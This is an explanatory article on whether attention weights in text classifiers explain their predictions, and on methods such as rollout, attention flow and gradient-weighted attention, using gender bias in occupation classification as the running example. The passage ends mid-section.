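# Using attention weights to explain and correct text classifier predictions

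## Attention in text classifiers, and how explanations and bias are judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, nurse or dentist. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into lists of numbers and learn from labelled examples how to combine them. Many of these networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each word and uses the weights to average the words' lists of numbers. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they look like percentages and are easy to print next to the words. People use them to explain why a classifier chose a label and to check whether it relied on words such as "she" or "Muslim". Some researchers also change the weights after training to make a classifier less biased. These uses assume that a word's attention weight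 measures its influence on the prediction, but researchers disagree about when that is true.

In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to decide whether short biographies described nurses or dentists. In a sentence such as "She is an R.N. in Ohio", "R.N." stands for registered nurse, so a human reader needs no other word to choose nurse. "She" is also evidence, though weaker, since more nurses than dentists are women. A classifier could reach the right answer through either word, but one that relies on "she" could misclassify a man who is a nurse.

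### From words to a prediction

The simplest way to use attention is attention pooling, in which the network takes one weighted average over the words just before it produces its output. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a typical classifier of this type in *Bias in Bios*.

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are six: "She", "is", "an", "R.N.", "in", "Ohio". It then looks up a vector for each token in a table $E$ of word embeddings:

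$$e_t = E[x_t]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. At this stage "R.N." has the same vector whatever sentence it stands in.

Next comes an encoder, which is optional:

$$h_t = \mathrm{Enc}(e_1, \dots, e_T)_t$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes the words one at a time and keeps a running state. One GRU runs from left to right and another from right to left, and $h_t$ joins their two states at position $t$. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) does the same job with a different internal design. Mehrabi and colleagues left out the encoder and applied attention directly to the embeddings, so $h_t = e_t$ in their classifier.

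The network now gives each position a score, a single number that can be positive or negative:

$$u_t = w^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $w$ are parameters that training sets, and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(u_s)}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for "She", 1.5 for "R.N.", 0.5 for "Ohio" and 0 for each of the other three words. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 1.65 and three ones, which add up to 16.52. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.45 for "She", 0.27 for "R.N.", 0.10 for "Ohio" and 0.06 for each of the rest. Since the weights must sum to one, a lower score for "She" would raise the weight of every other word.

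The weights then set each position's share in a weighted sum,

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

and a final layer turns the sum into a probability for each label:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o c + b_o)$$

The weight of 0.45 on "She" doesn't show which label the word favours. That depends on the vector $h_1$ and the output parameters $W_o$, and if a vector favours neither label, a large weight on it doesn't help decide between them. The training data doesn't mark which words should get a high weight. Training adjusts all the parameters together, including those that produce the attention weights, to get the labels right.

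Other designs compute the score differently. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a general form in which the score compares $h_t$ with a second vector, the query. If the task is to answer a question about a text, the query represents the question. One common score multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, adds the results and applies a $\tanh$, much as above. Another takes the dot product of the two vectors and divides it by the square root of their dimension.

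### Self-attention in transformers

The transformer, the architecture of BERT and of most large language models since, uses attention in a different place. In attention pooling there is one set of weights for the whole text. In self-attention every token has its own query and therefore its own set of weights. For each token $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, each by multiplying the token's current state by a learned matrix. It then computes

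$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights form a square matrix. The row for "R.N." holds six numbers that sum to one, and they set how much of each word's value vector goes into the new state at "R.N.".

A transformer layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned matrices each time, and each of these computations is an attention head. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 matrices of attention weights. For our six words, that is 5,184 weights, compared with six for attention pooling. A user who wants one number per word has to decide how to combine the 5,184 weights.

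Most of these weights are also far from the output. After the heads compute their sums, each layer adds back the token's previous state (a residual connection), rescales the result, and passes it through a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) notes that the feed-forward parts contain most of the parameters in such a layer, so analyzing the attention weights alone misses much of what the layer does.

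### Contextual mixing

An encoder mixes information between words, which makes the attention weights harder to interpret. The left-to-right GRU processes "She is an" before "R.N.", so the state at "R.N." may carry information about "She". The right-to-left GRU processes "R.N." before "She". A weight of 0.45 on the position of "She" may therefore pass some information about "R.N." to the output, and the weight on "R.N." may pass some about "She". This is contextual mixing, and an encoder that does it is a contextual encoder.

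The effect is intended, because words often need their neighbours to make sense. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong it is in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They ran 408 examples through BERT as its developers released it and computed how sensitive the state at each position was to a small change in each input word, scaling the sensitivities to sum to one over the input. The word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases. Close neighbours contributed most of the remaining sensitivity.

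These percentages come from gradients, so they measure how fast a state would change as a word's input changes, not how much of the state that word supplies. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original word from its last-layer state 93% of the time, using a simple linear mapping and a search for the nearest match in the sentence. The state at "R.N." is therefore still recognisable as that of "R.N.", though much of its surroundings is mixed in. They conclude that interpreting self-attention as how much one word attends to another is misleading, because after the first layer the weights connect mixtures of words.

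Without an encoder, each state depends only on its own word, so setting the weight of "She" to zero and rescaling the other weights has exactly the same effect as deleting "She" from the text. This is no longer true when an encoder passes information between words, because the states at other positions still contain information about "She". Jain and Wallace tested both a bidirectional LSTM, which mixes information in this way, and an "average" encoder, which transforms each word separately.

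### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Attention weights entered language processing through machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) avoided compressing a long sentence into one fixed-length vector by computing a new weighted sum of the source words' vectors for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights in a grid of English against French words and took the brighter squares to show which source words were more important. The plots looked sensible, with the French word "zone" lining up with "Area" in "European Economic Area", two words further along. But by their own description, each vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the word at that position was important by itself.

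The practice soon moved to classifiers. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in each document, and displayed the weights. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) used heat maps to show which words went into a sentence's representation. These pictures usually colour the text itself, more strongly where the weight is larger, and the visualisation tool *AttViz* (2020) also builds on this format. De-Arteaga and colleagues based their classifier on the one by Yang, Yang and colleagues but kept only the word level. They made a picture of this kind for a biography of Bill Gates, in which the classifier predicted "software engineer" and the words "software" and "architect" were strongly coloured.

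Pictures like that are persuasive, and the interpretation became common. Jain and Wallace quote Li and colleagues, who wrote in 2016, "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace tested this assumption in 2019 and largely rejected it, which began a dispute that is still going. Three years later, in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) still called each weight a direct indication of how important its vector is.

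Explaining a prediction with attention weights requires access to the model's internals. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, distinguish model-aware explanations, which use a model's internal structure and include those based on attention, from model-agnostic ones, which need only its inputs and outputs. A classifier's developer can read the attention weights, and so can anyone who downloads a model with published parameters. For example, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, computed attention-based explanations for BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, all of which can be downloaded. A job applicant assessed by a company's private system cannot see the weights. An outside auditor who can submit texts and see the resulting probabilities can still remove or mask a word and record how the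 output changes, a method called leave-one-out or occlusion.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map of attention weights is one kind of attribution, which gives each input word a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists attention weights alongside methods that remove words, use gradients, or fit a simpler model around a single prediction. These methods can disagree about the same sentence, so we need a standard for judging them.

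Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been mixing up two standards. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the heat map for "She is an R.N. in Ohio" puts nearly all its colour on "R.N.", but the classifier switches to dentist when "He" replaces "She". The heat map is plausible, because most people would have picked "R.N." themselves, but it is unfaithful, because it hides the pronoun's effect from an auditor looking for bias. Highlighting "She" would be more accurate, though less convincing to readers.

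Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case. They also argue that asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model works, so they can only say whether it looks right to them.

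Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not show whether it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with coloured punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the colours had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun treats this kind of helpfulness as a separate quality, called utility.

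Faithfulness therefore needs tests on the model itself, such as deleting the words with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly apply this to attention, arguing that a claim that a component is interpretable by design still has to be tested. They expect no method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose some detail. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems the right approach to attention too, since its faithfulness depends so much on whether the classifier has an encoder.

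### The Bias in Bios dataset

To study gender bias in predicting occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations, from 1,406 biographies of rappers to 118,400 of professors. The median biography is 72 tokens long. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and the classifier predicts it from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns and acknowledge that using only two genders is a simplification.

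Gendered words help in this task because the share of women differs so much between occupations. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a dataset and 35% of the dentists are women (again invented figures). The word "she" then multiplies the odds of nurse against dentist by 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6. Training rewards any pattern that reduces errors, including this one. But the gain in accuracy is small when the rest of the biography is informative. Mehrabi and colleagues measured 95.8% accuracy on nurses and dentists with gendered words left in and 94.6% with them masked before training, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

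Text still contains information about gender after first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" are removed. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted these words and trained a second network to predict the person's gender from what was left. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it was right 68.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Part of the remaining signal comes from proxy words such as "husband", which correlate with membership of a group without naming it.

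### Three measures of bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias by the true positive rate difference. The true positive rate is the share of people who really have an occupation whom the classifier recognises as having it:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y)$$

where $g$ is a gender, $y$ an occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The measure is the gap between the two genders. If the classifier recognises 95 of 100 female nurses and 75 of 100 male nurses, the rates are 0.95 and 0.75. The true positive rate difference is 0.20.

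Mehrabi and colleagues found a gap of almost that size, 0.19 for nurses and 0.05 for dentists, in an uncorrected classifier. Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a simple word-presence classifier that recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see an even smaller share of women.

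Demographic parity ignores who is really a nurse. It is the condition that the classifier gives the positive label equally often to each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = a) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = b)$$

If the classifier labels 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men as nurses, the rates are 0.60 and 0.20, and the parity gap is the difference, 0.40.

Whether that gap is a fault depends on the task. If 60 of those women and 20 of those men really are nurses, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a parity gap of 0.40 and a true positive rate difference of zero, so demographic parity can require errors when the task is predicting occupations. It makes more sense when the groups should get the label equally often, as when two sets of comments differ only in the gender of the people in them. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) uses it in that setting, comparing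 sentences with their original gender words against the same sentences with the gender words flipped. The paper reports one minus the gap, so 1 is the fairest score and 0 the least fair.

Individual unfairness looks at one text at a time. Wang and colleagues replace the text's sensitive words, the ones that name or reveal a demographic group, with those of another group and record how far the probability of the predicted label moves. For two groups the formula is

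$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x') \right|$$

where $x'$ is the text after the swap and $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the original. With more than two groups, they average the probability over all the alternatives before subtracting. If "She is an R.N. in Ohio" gets a probability of 0.92 for nurse and "He is an R.N. in Ohio" gets 0.71, the individual unfairness is 0.21. The label is nurse both times.

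De-Arteaga and colleagues had run a coarser version of this test. They removed first names, swapped the other gendered words and counted only changes of label. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% of biographies with their attention network, and for 12.2% with a classifier that averages word embeddings without attention. Counting changed labels misses cases like the one above, where the probability of "nurse" drops by a fifth but "nurse" remains the predicted occupation. Both versions also depend on a list of words to swap, so a classifier that ignored "she" and relied on "husband" could get a perfect score if "husband" were not on the list.

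A classifier can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. In an experiment on toxic comments, Wang and colleagues trained BERT with extra copies of the training texts in which the words for racial groups were swapped. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the gap between the groups in the share of toxic comments missed (equal in size to the true positive rate difference) rose from 10 to 18 percentage points.

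## How attention weights are turned into word scores

With attention pooling, each word's attention weight is used directly as its score, so in the invented example above "She" scores 0.45 and "R.N." scores 0.27. The score doesn't show which label the word supports, and with a contextual encoder it partly reflects other words.

A transformer computes thousands of attention weights for a single sentence, and several methods reduce them to one score per word. The simplest uses a few weights from the last layer. Others follow the weights through all the layers, include the vectors that the weights multiply, or measure how the output depends on each weight.

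### Raw attention

BERT adds a classification token in front of the text and a separator token at the end. The output layer computes the prediction only from the classification token's final state. Researchers therefore usually start with the row of attention weights that the last layer uses to update the classification token. They average this row across the 12 heads, leave out the entries for the two added tokens, and call the result raw attention.

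"She is an R.N. in Ohio" becomes eight tokens, so each head has an 8 × 8 matrix of weights, and the 144 heads together have 9,216 weights. Raw attention uses 96 of them. The 672 weights in the last layer's other rows don't affect the prediction, because they only change final states that the output layer ignores. The remaining 8,448 weights are in the eleven lower layers and help determine what each position contains when the last layer begins. If the position of "R.N." contains a lot of information about "She" by then, a large weight on that position is partly a weight on "She".

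Attention weights can also be too uniform to distinguish one word from another. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. The model was right 96% of the time, but in the examples they plotted, the classification token's weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Their explanation is that the states in the higher layers have mixed so much that they may all carry similar information.

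### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. It starts from one attention matrix per layer, the average over that layer's heads. To represent the residual connection, which carries over a token's previous state, they average each matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then they multiply the results, with the last layer on the left:

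$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The classification token's row of $R$ gives the word scores.

Here is the calculation for two layers and three tokens: the classification token, "She" and "R.N.", in that order. Suppose the weights are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

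Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the product is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.22 & 0.26 \\ 0.24 & 0.54 & 0.22 \\ 0.24 & 0.30 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}$$

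The rollout score of 0.22 for "She" is the sum of the contributions from three paths between the classification token at the top and the word "She" at the bottom. The path through the classification token's own earlier state contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, the path through the position of "She" contributes 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the path through the position of "R.N." contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Raw attention gives "R.N." three times the score of "She" (0.6 against 0.2). Rollout gives the two words similar scores because much of the content at the position of "R.N." came from "She" in the first layer.

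In the verb task, rollout matched the effect of blanking out each word much better than raw attention did (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.29 in the last layer). But it rests on strong assumptions, because it treats a layer as a fixed mixture of half previous state and half attention. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that this leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a transformer and explicitly decline to treat it as a faithful attribution.

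Biccari and colleagues also analyse how the rows of the product $R$ come to resemble each other. They measure the difference between two rows as half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The largest difference between any two rows is the Dobrushin coefficient, which is 0 when all the rows are identical. In the example it is 0.70 for $\hat{A}^{(1)}$ and 0.32 for $R$. They show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average of all the rows. The classification token's row is then nearly the same as any other token's row, so it describes which tokens attract attention in general rather than anything particular to the prediction. The coefficient fell with depth in the transformers they trained, which predicted people's ages from metabolic measurements. The theorem also holds for text classifiers, though how fast the rows converge depends on the weights.

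Rollout also doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. One of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences begins with "the article on" and ends with "large systems", just before a missing verb. The verb should be singular to agree with its subject, "article", but "systems" wrongly suggests a plural. Rollout gave both words relatively high scores. The scores would also be the same whichever label was being explained. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, still used rollout on photographs of birds, on the grounds that each photograph contains only one labelled object. That justification doesn't apply to a biography in which some words suggest a nurse and others a dentist.

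### Attention flow

Attention flow, also from Abnar and Zuidema, uses the same averaged matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A word's score is the maximum flow from the classification token's final state to that word without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along a path, whereas rollout multiplies them.

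In the example, the three paths to "She" have capacities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.5. The paths to "R.N." have the same capacities. With only two layers, these paths share no pipes, so their capacities add up. In a deeper network, many paths share pipes, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to divide the capacity among them.

| Method | Classification token | "She" | "R.N." |
|---|---|---|---|
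| Raw attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Flow | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The flow scores don't sum to one, because the method computes each word's maximum flow separately. The tie between the two words is fairly typical, as Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores over a set of important words without distinguishing sharply between them.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reports a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values, and that raw attention weights cannot be. A Shapley value is a player's fair share of a game's total, based on how much that player adds to every possible group of the others. With flow, the total is an amount of attention, not the probability of "nurse", so dividing it fairly among the words can still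 explain the prediction poorly.

Computation time is a practical obstacle. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, it grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and as $d^2n^4$ for flow. Both methods also need a correction in decoders such as Llama, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because early tokens are visible to more positions and get higher scores for that reason alone.

### The length of the vectors

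All of these scores use the weights and ignore the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing to the sum. They write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Their score is the length of each term:

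$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose "Ohio" has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5, while "R.N." has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. "Ohio" has twice the weight of "R.N.", but its norm-weighted score (weight times vector length) is half as large, at 0.3 compared with 0.6.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT to find out how much this matters in practice. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. They also found that common words contribute less because their vectors are shorter, an effect that a heat map of the weights doesn't show. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector (rarer words had longer vectors) but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

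The discrepancy was largest for the separator token, which received very large attention weights but contributed little to the sums because its vectors tended to be short wherever its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the classification token and close to zero for ordinary words.

### Attention sinks

The separator token is an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content justifies. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of such sinks. In BERT the sinks are mostly the two added tokens, and individual heads often give these tokens and punctuation marks more than half of their attention. In Llama and similar models the main sink is the first token, which can get the largest weight in as many as 98% of the heads.

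A common explanation starts from the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one. A head must therefore assign all its weight even when a sentence doesn't contain the pattern it responds to, such as a link between a verb and its object. It can come close to doing nothing by putting most of the weight on a token with a short vector, which adds little to the sum. The measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues support this account for BERT.

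Attention sinks can badly distort word scores. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translation model whose end-of-sentence token absorbed about 83% of the attention on the source text, leaving about 12% for content words. Keeping only those words and rescaling their weights to sum to one makes every weight about eight times larger. A difference of one percentage point between two words then becomes about eight points, which a heat map will show as a clear preference.

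It would be wrong, though, to conclude that sinks never do anything. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that length is not enough either, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. They measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the layer's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

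Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the transformed value vector that Kobayashi and colleagues write as $f(x_j)$. The scores sum to one over all tokens and heads, and they can be negative. If the weighted vectors of two tokens are (3, 1) and (−1, 0), the output is (2, 1) and the scores are 1.4 and −0.4. A score based on length alone would be positive for both tokens, so it would not show that the second token's vector points partly against the output.

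With this measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the vectors of sink tokens in large language models pointed against those of the other tokens. The sinks cancelled part of what the other tokens contributed, so a token with no meaning of its own can still affect the result. Contribution weights were also better than attention weights or vector lengths at identifying the tokens whose removal disrupted the models. But like a vector's length, a contribution weight describes what a token adds to one layer's output, not whether that addition makes "nurse" more likely.

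### Gradient-weighted attention

To make the scores depend on the label, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output for a chosen label changes as that weight increases. They compute the products in every head, replace negative ones with zero and average over the $H$ heads of the layer:

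$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. They then combine the layers much as rollout does. Starting with $R = I$, they go up through the layers and update

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The classification token's row of the final $R$ gives the scores for the chosen label. To get scores for "dentist" instead of "nurse", the calculation is repeated with the gradients for "dentist". The gradients also partly solve the problem of averaging over heads, because a head that has no effect on the label has gradients near zero and contributes almost nothing to the average.

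Eggen and colleagues justify multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. If the output were a linear function of the attention weights, with no constant term, it would equal the sum of these products, and each product would be that weight's exact share of the output. A transformer is not linear, so the products are only approximate shares. The gradient also measures the effect of raising one weight while the others stay fixed, but in the model the softmax would lower the other weights in the row.

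Setting negative products to zero can also overstate a word's support for a label. Suppose one head gives "She" a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 for "nurse", and another gives it a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −1. The products are 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero. Replacing the negative product with zero raises the average to 0.1, so "She" appears to support "nurse" even though its two effects cancel. A word that only counts against the chosen label gets a score of zero. Someone checking whether "She" made "dentist" less likely would have to compute the scores for "nurse" as well.

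### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score for the chosen label instead of the attention weights. It divides that score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the words. In its basic form for a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If a unit's share, or relevance, is 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The shares at every layer add up to the original score, a property called conservation. The word scores therefore account for the whole output score, which attention weights alone do not.

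Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that the basic rule doesn't in general conserve the total in such a product. With residual connections, the total is correct, but the individual shares can be much larger than the output. If the two parts of a sum are 10 and −9, for example, the output is 1 but the shares are 10 and −9. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares to deal with both problems. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, discard negative products and multiply the results through the layers. These last steps make the scores specific to a label, but the final word scores no longer add up to the output.

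A simpler remedy, proposed in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. The attention step is then an ordinary weighted sum, so the basic rule applies. The factor by which the normalisation step rescales each state can be treated the same way. But holding the attention weights constant leaves out a word's effect on those weights. If "She" affects the prediction by drawing more attention to "R.N.", the credit for that change goes to "R.N.".

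Some versions of relevance propagation cover only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to identify which heads mattered, but did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks.

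Conservation fixes the sum of the word scores but not how to divide it among the words, and different rules divide it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method depends on choices like this one and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A heat map is therefore hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which method produced it.

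### Learning word scores from human rationales

In all the methods above, a researcher chooses the formula. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small neural network, ExpNet, to find one, leaving BERT unchanged. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies one weight from the classification token to that token and one in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units and an output unit turn these weights into an estimated probability that the token is important.

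ExpNet learns from rationales, which are the words marked in each text as justifying its correct label. Mihaila used three datasets: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive or negative), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical, here only the ungrammatical ones) and HateXplain (hateful and offensive social media posts). HateXplain came with human rationales. For SST-2 and CoLA, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples, and two people marked the test examples. Mihaila tested ExpNet on each dataset after training it on the other two, so the version tested on HateXplain had learned only from Claude's markings.

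The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of words marked by the method that people had also marked) with recall (the share of words marked by people that the method also marked). ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three datasets. The 13 baselines included raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention, relevance propagation, Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at the last hidden layer) and a method that marks words at random.

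| Test dataset | Random | Raw attention | Rollout | Best non-random baseline | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.133 | 0.350 (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.398 |
| CoLA | 0.387 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) | 0.468 |
| HateXplain | 0.293 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.396 (Grad-CAM) | 0.473 |

The CoLA results are less impressive than they look. Random marking beat all 12 other baselines, and the 95% confidence interval for ExpNet, 0.389 to 0.547, begins almost exactly at the random score. Much of this is probably because each non-random baseline had to mark a fixed number of words, 15 for CoLA, and many of the sentences are so short that this meant marking nearly everything. Raw attention found every word that people had marked, but only 21% of the words it marked were right. ExpNet had no fixed number to mark. On a measure based only on how the words were ranked,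 with no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

On SST-2, ExpNet had lower precision than gradient-weighted attention (0.285 against 0.391) but a higher F1 score, because it found 66% of the words people had marked, while gradient-weighted attention found 32%. ExpNet did this by marking more than twice as many words as people had.

Training on rationales is also unlikely to make the scores more faithful. It rewards agreement with the words annotators marked, regardless of which words the classifier used. If a classifier recognises a nurse mainly from "She" while the annotators mark "R.N.", the training favours "R.N.". Mihaila acknowledges that the scores reflect how annotators reason and are not ground truth.

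One of Mihaila's own results shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On HateXplain, ExpNet matched human judgement best when it used only the weights from each word to the classification token, with an F1 score of 0.503, better than the version with all 24 weights. But these weights belong to rows of the last layer that have no effect on the prediction, so replacing them with any other numbers would change neither BERT's label nor its probability. They may still be correlated with something that BERT does use.

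Mihaila defends plausibility as the better standard because tests of faithfulness are also flawed. Deleting words produces unnatural texts, and a model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Those problems are real, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's judgements can't show whether an explanation is faithful. ExpNet's design also doesn't require human rationales. One could train the same network to predict how much the output changes when each word is left out, and its scores would then at least estimate each word's effect on the classifier.

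## Whether highly attended words are the ones that move the prediction

Nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on, so researchers test attention weights indirectly. They can score the words by another method, such as gradients or leave-one-out, and check whether the rankings agree. They can also remove the most attended words and measure how much the prediction changes. In 2019 two teams independently ran such tests on classifiers with attention pooling. Both found that the weights were a poor guide to importance when an encoder had mixed information between the words.

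### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of words at a time. If there are no ties, it is

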